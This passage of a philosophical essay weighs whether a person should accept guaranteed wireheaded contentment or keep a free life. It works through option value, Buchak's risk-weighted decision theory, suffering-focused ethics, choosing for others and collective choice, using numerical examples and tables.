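3f + 7(1 − f) = 7 − 4f.

The good life still gives 9, so waiting gives 8 − 2f on average, which is more than 7 when f is below one half. If she has sixty years left, waiting is better on average as long as a bad spell would last less than thirty years. The limit is one half because she expects to be one point worse off than in contentment while she is finding out, and one point better off afterwards.

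This result assumes that the offer stays open. If there is only a probability q that she can still enter contentment when she wants to, waiting gives 6 + 2q(1 − f). With a bad spell of twelve years out of sixty, q has to be above 62.5 per cent for waiting to be the better choice.

Nora also has to recognise when her life has become permanently bad. If she is depressed, she may assume after one bad year that the rest of her life will be bad, and switch too early. She may also never switch, because she always expects the next year to be better.

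The example also assumes that nobody can leave contentment. If Nora could leave, entering now would only postpone her free life, though in the meantime she would learn nothing about how that life might go. In practice, a right to leave may not help her if the current removes her wish to leave.

A more serious weakness in the hedonist's case for waiting is that it depends on a good free life being happier than contentment. If contentment gave 8, waiting would be better only if the bad spell took up less than a fifth of Nora's life. A device that worked as its enthusiasts hope might well give 9 or more, and then a hedonist should enter at once.

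Someone who values freedom enough shouldn't enter even after her life has gone badly. Contentment is worth 7 and a bad free life is worth 3 + w, so Nora should stay free whatever happens if w is above 4. If w is below 4, she does better by keeping the offer open than by promising herself never to use it.

### What keeping a choice open is worth

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently developed the idea for decisions about land. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could leave a forest standing and still cut it down later, but they couldn't get the old forest back after building the road.

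A planner might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the option with the higher total. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have made this mistake.

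In Fisher's model, a decision-maker chooses whether to develop a piece of land now, and learns the future benefits before the second period. The option value is

the average of the better option in each case − the better of the two averages.

If Nora finds out immediately how her life will go, the first term is 8, the average of 9 and 7. The second is 7, because contentment gives her more happiness than the free life's average of 6. The option is therefore worth one point of happiness. Its value can't be negative, since a person who learns more can always do what she would have done anyway, and it doesn't depend on her disliking risk. But Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it.

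This doesn't mean people should always wait. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of keeping the option open. If Nora's bad spell would last a fifth of her life, what she learns is worth 0.8 points, because she gains one point on average for the other four fifths. She loses 0.2 points while she waits, so her net gain is 0.6 points.

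*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for flexibility holds widely but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. Nora might dread a few terrible years so much that decades of happiness wouldn't make up for them. She could then reasonably enter contentment now, even though waiting offers her more happiness on average.

### Preferring a sure thing

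*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient who must choose between two treatments. One is certain to shorten her life by two years, and the other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by eighteen. She loses fewer years on average with the second (1.8), but it seems perfectly rational to choose the first.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows for such caution. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains, one starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. For Nora's free life, leaving freedom aside, this gives

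3 + r(½) × 6,

where r(½) is the weight she puts on an improvement that has an even chance of happening. If she weights it by its probability, she gets the ordinary average, 6. A cautious person might square the probability, as in one of Buchak's examples. The weight is then a quarter and the free life is worth only 4.5. Nora's freedom is the same whether her life goes well or badly, so it keeps its full value, and she should stay free if w is above 2.5.

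Caution also weakens the case for waiting. Nora's worst outcome is now 7 − 4f and her best is 9, so waiting is worth 7.5 − 3f. If she is a hedonist, she should wait only when the bad spell would take up less than a sixth of her life (ten years out of sixty).

Buchak thinks there is a limit to reasonable caution. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) reports her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to that limit. The table applies her theory to several attitudes, and its last column assumes that w is zero.

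| Attitude to risk | Weight on the improvement | Happiness value of the free life | Stay free for good if w is above | Wait if the bad spell is shorter than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes risk (square root of the probability) | 0.71 | 7.2 | 0 | Any length |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 6 | 1 | 1/2 of life |
| Cautious (probability squared) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1/6 of life |
| Near Buchak's limit | 0.17 | 4 | 3 | 1/10 of life |

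Two people who agree about the value of freedom and the odds of happiness can still choose differently if their attitudes to risk differ. But those attitudes stop mattering once w is above 4, because even a bad free life is then better than contentment.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational. Much of the debate concerns a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If people weight the value of each prize by its probability, no set of values can justify both preferences, but Buchak's theory can justify them.

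Regret might explain such choices, since losing a gamble is worse after turning down a sure million. But it can't explain Nora's choice, because her 3 already includes any regret she would feel.

*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that, on Buchak's theory, someone who likes two options equally may not be happy to let chance pick between them, though she should be. If Nora squares her probabilities and w is exactly 2.5, both futures are worth 7 to her, but a coin toss between them is worth only about 6.6. The paper also objects that neither the ordinary theory nor Buchak's lets people's attitudes to risk depend on what is at stake. This matters for Nora, who might happily gamble with an evening but be very cautious with the rest of her life.

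### Free lives with severe suffering

A happiness of 3 is unpleasant, but some lives are far worse. Suppose the scale continues below zero, and one free life in a hundred is a torment that scores −50. The other bad lives still score 3, and half of all lives still score 9. The average falls only from 6 to about 5.5, so freedom has to be worth about 1.5 points instead of 1. This seems a very small adjustment for how much the hundredth person suffers.

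In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) defend views that give priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. They ask readers to imagine someone whose whole family has just been murdered. This person feels horrible, has not consented to feeling that way, and may judge that nothing good could make up for it. Someone whose life is already fine is not a victim in a comparable way if they miss out on extra pleasure. They conclude that preventing severe suffering is always more important than creating something good.

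This is probably the strongest case for guaranteed contentment. Keeping the wire in reserve only partly answers it, because agony can come without warning, and it can come to small children or people too ill to ask for help. Switching to the wire later doesn't undo the suffering that came before. Only a guarantee for everybody would ensure that nobody ever suffered like this.

However, the argument supports removing agony, which may not require wireheading. Knutsson and Vinding doubt that pleasure has any positive value for its own sake. If they are right, a treatment that reliably prevented severe suffering would achieve everything that matters about contentment, and people could go on running their own lives. Reducing misery would also change the conclusion if we simply average the outcomes. If better medicine or a higher set point raised Nora's bad outcome from 3 to 5, her free life would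 average 7, and giving freedom any value at all would make that life the better choice.

Knutsson and Vinding also give moral weight to the victim's own judgement. That is a good reason to offer the wire to a man in unbearable pain who wants it, and a reason to respect someone like Freud, who preferred pain to a clouded mind. Some suffering-focused views include separate duties to protect autonomy, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) notes that most such views hold that other things matter too. So one can give priority to reducing suffering and still oppose wiring people who don't want it.

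The number of free lives that are this bad is hard to estimate. Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* reports that a median of 7 per cent of adults across 142 countries were "suffering" in 2024, down from 12 per cent in 2014. Gallup counts people as suffering if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below out of 10. But a bored, disappointed man could give those ratings without being in agony, and a woman with excruciating headaches could rate her life at 8. The decline still suggests that free societies can reduce misery without a wire, though it does not guarantee that they will continue to.

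### Choosing for someone else

Nora can use her own attitude to risk when she decides for herself, but it is less clear which attitude she should use for her daughter. Buchak thinks we should use the other person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable one. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on other people's behalf than those people would be for themselves, even if they are rational and well informed.

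Such caution seems to favour contentment, since near Buchak's limit Nora should keep her daughter free only if freedom is worth more than 3 points. But contentment guarantees only happiness. If Nora doesn't know whether her daughter will grow up to value freedom at 0 or at 6, wiring her is also a gamble, because her daughter might lose almost nothing or most of what she would have cared about.

If a planner lets a million people live freely and their luck is independent, about half will end up at 9 and half at 3. Each person takes a big risk, but the population's average is almost certain to be about 6. A cautious planner who looks only at the total will therefore keep people free if w is above 1. If everyone squares their probabilities, as Nora might, a planner who respects each person's own caution will keep them free only if w is above 2.5. The two planners will agree if everyone shares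 the same luck, for example because the whole civilisation will either flourish or collapse.

Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours looking at each person's prospects. In his example, someone must choose between two ways of dividing lottery prizes between two people. Whichever ticket is drawn, their combined winnings are the same under both arrangements, but both people prefer the second because they are cautious. The chooser cannot justify picking the first by saying that the total was just as good.

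Mogensen also points out that this method fails for people who would exist in only some of a gamble's possible outcomes. They have no level of well-being in the outcomes where they don't exist, so nobody can calculate what the whole gamble is worth to them. Uncertain freedom is a gamble of this kind, because its outcome would almost certainly affect which people came to exist. Planners therefore can't justify choosing contentment by appealing to the caution of distant generations.

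A planner who is very cautious about total well-being may also reach conclusions that few people would accept. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that because a long human future might contain vast happiness or vast misery, a cautious enough person who wants to maximise total well-being should prefer humanity to die out. He says in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that many people will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, though he remains agnostic himself. Anyone who defends guaranteed contentment with the same kind of caution has to explain why that caution doesn't lead to extinction when guaranteed contentment isn't available.

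### Choosing one future for everyone

Suppose half of a population gives freedom no weight and the other half values it at 5 points. The table shows how good each arrangement is for them, using ordinary averages and ignoring the option to wait.

| | Everyone gets contentment | Everyone stays free, with no offer | Each person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who value freedom at 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
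| People who value freedom at 5 | 7 | 11 | 11 |

Letting each person decide is at least as good for everyone as either of the other arrangements, so nobody has to weigh one group's gains against the other's losses. This is true only if people's choices don't make each other's lives worse, as they might if most of a town chose wireheading.

Disagreement among thoughtful people about the value of freedom is also a reason for a society to delay a decision it can't reverse. Some of them may be mistaken, and a free society can keep arguing and change its mind, whereas a society of wireheads couldn't discover the mistake. Delay would give people time to find out whether the device worked and whether milder treatments could work as well.

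Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a similar case for postponing decisions that could permanently fix a civilisation's values or institutions. In one of its examples, a world government would cut the risk of human extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. Forethought thinks this would be a bad trade. If the future without the government is worth 100 when humanity survives, it is worth 99 on average, compared with 95 under the government. Guaranteed contentment could be a bad trade in the same way if the freedom lost were worth more than the misery prevented.

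But a free society may not keep its options open either. It could collapse, or fall under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, and then it would lose both its freedom and its chance of contentment. If that danger were large and growing, waiting would be much less attractive.

Waiting is hardest on people who are suffering now. A society could let them use the wire, and regularly review that choice with those able to reconsider it, without requiring everyone else to use it.
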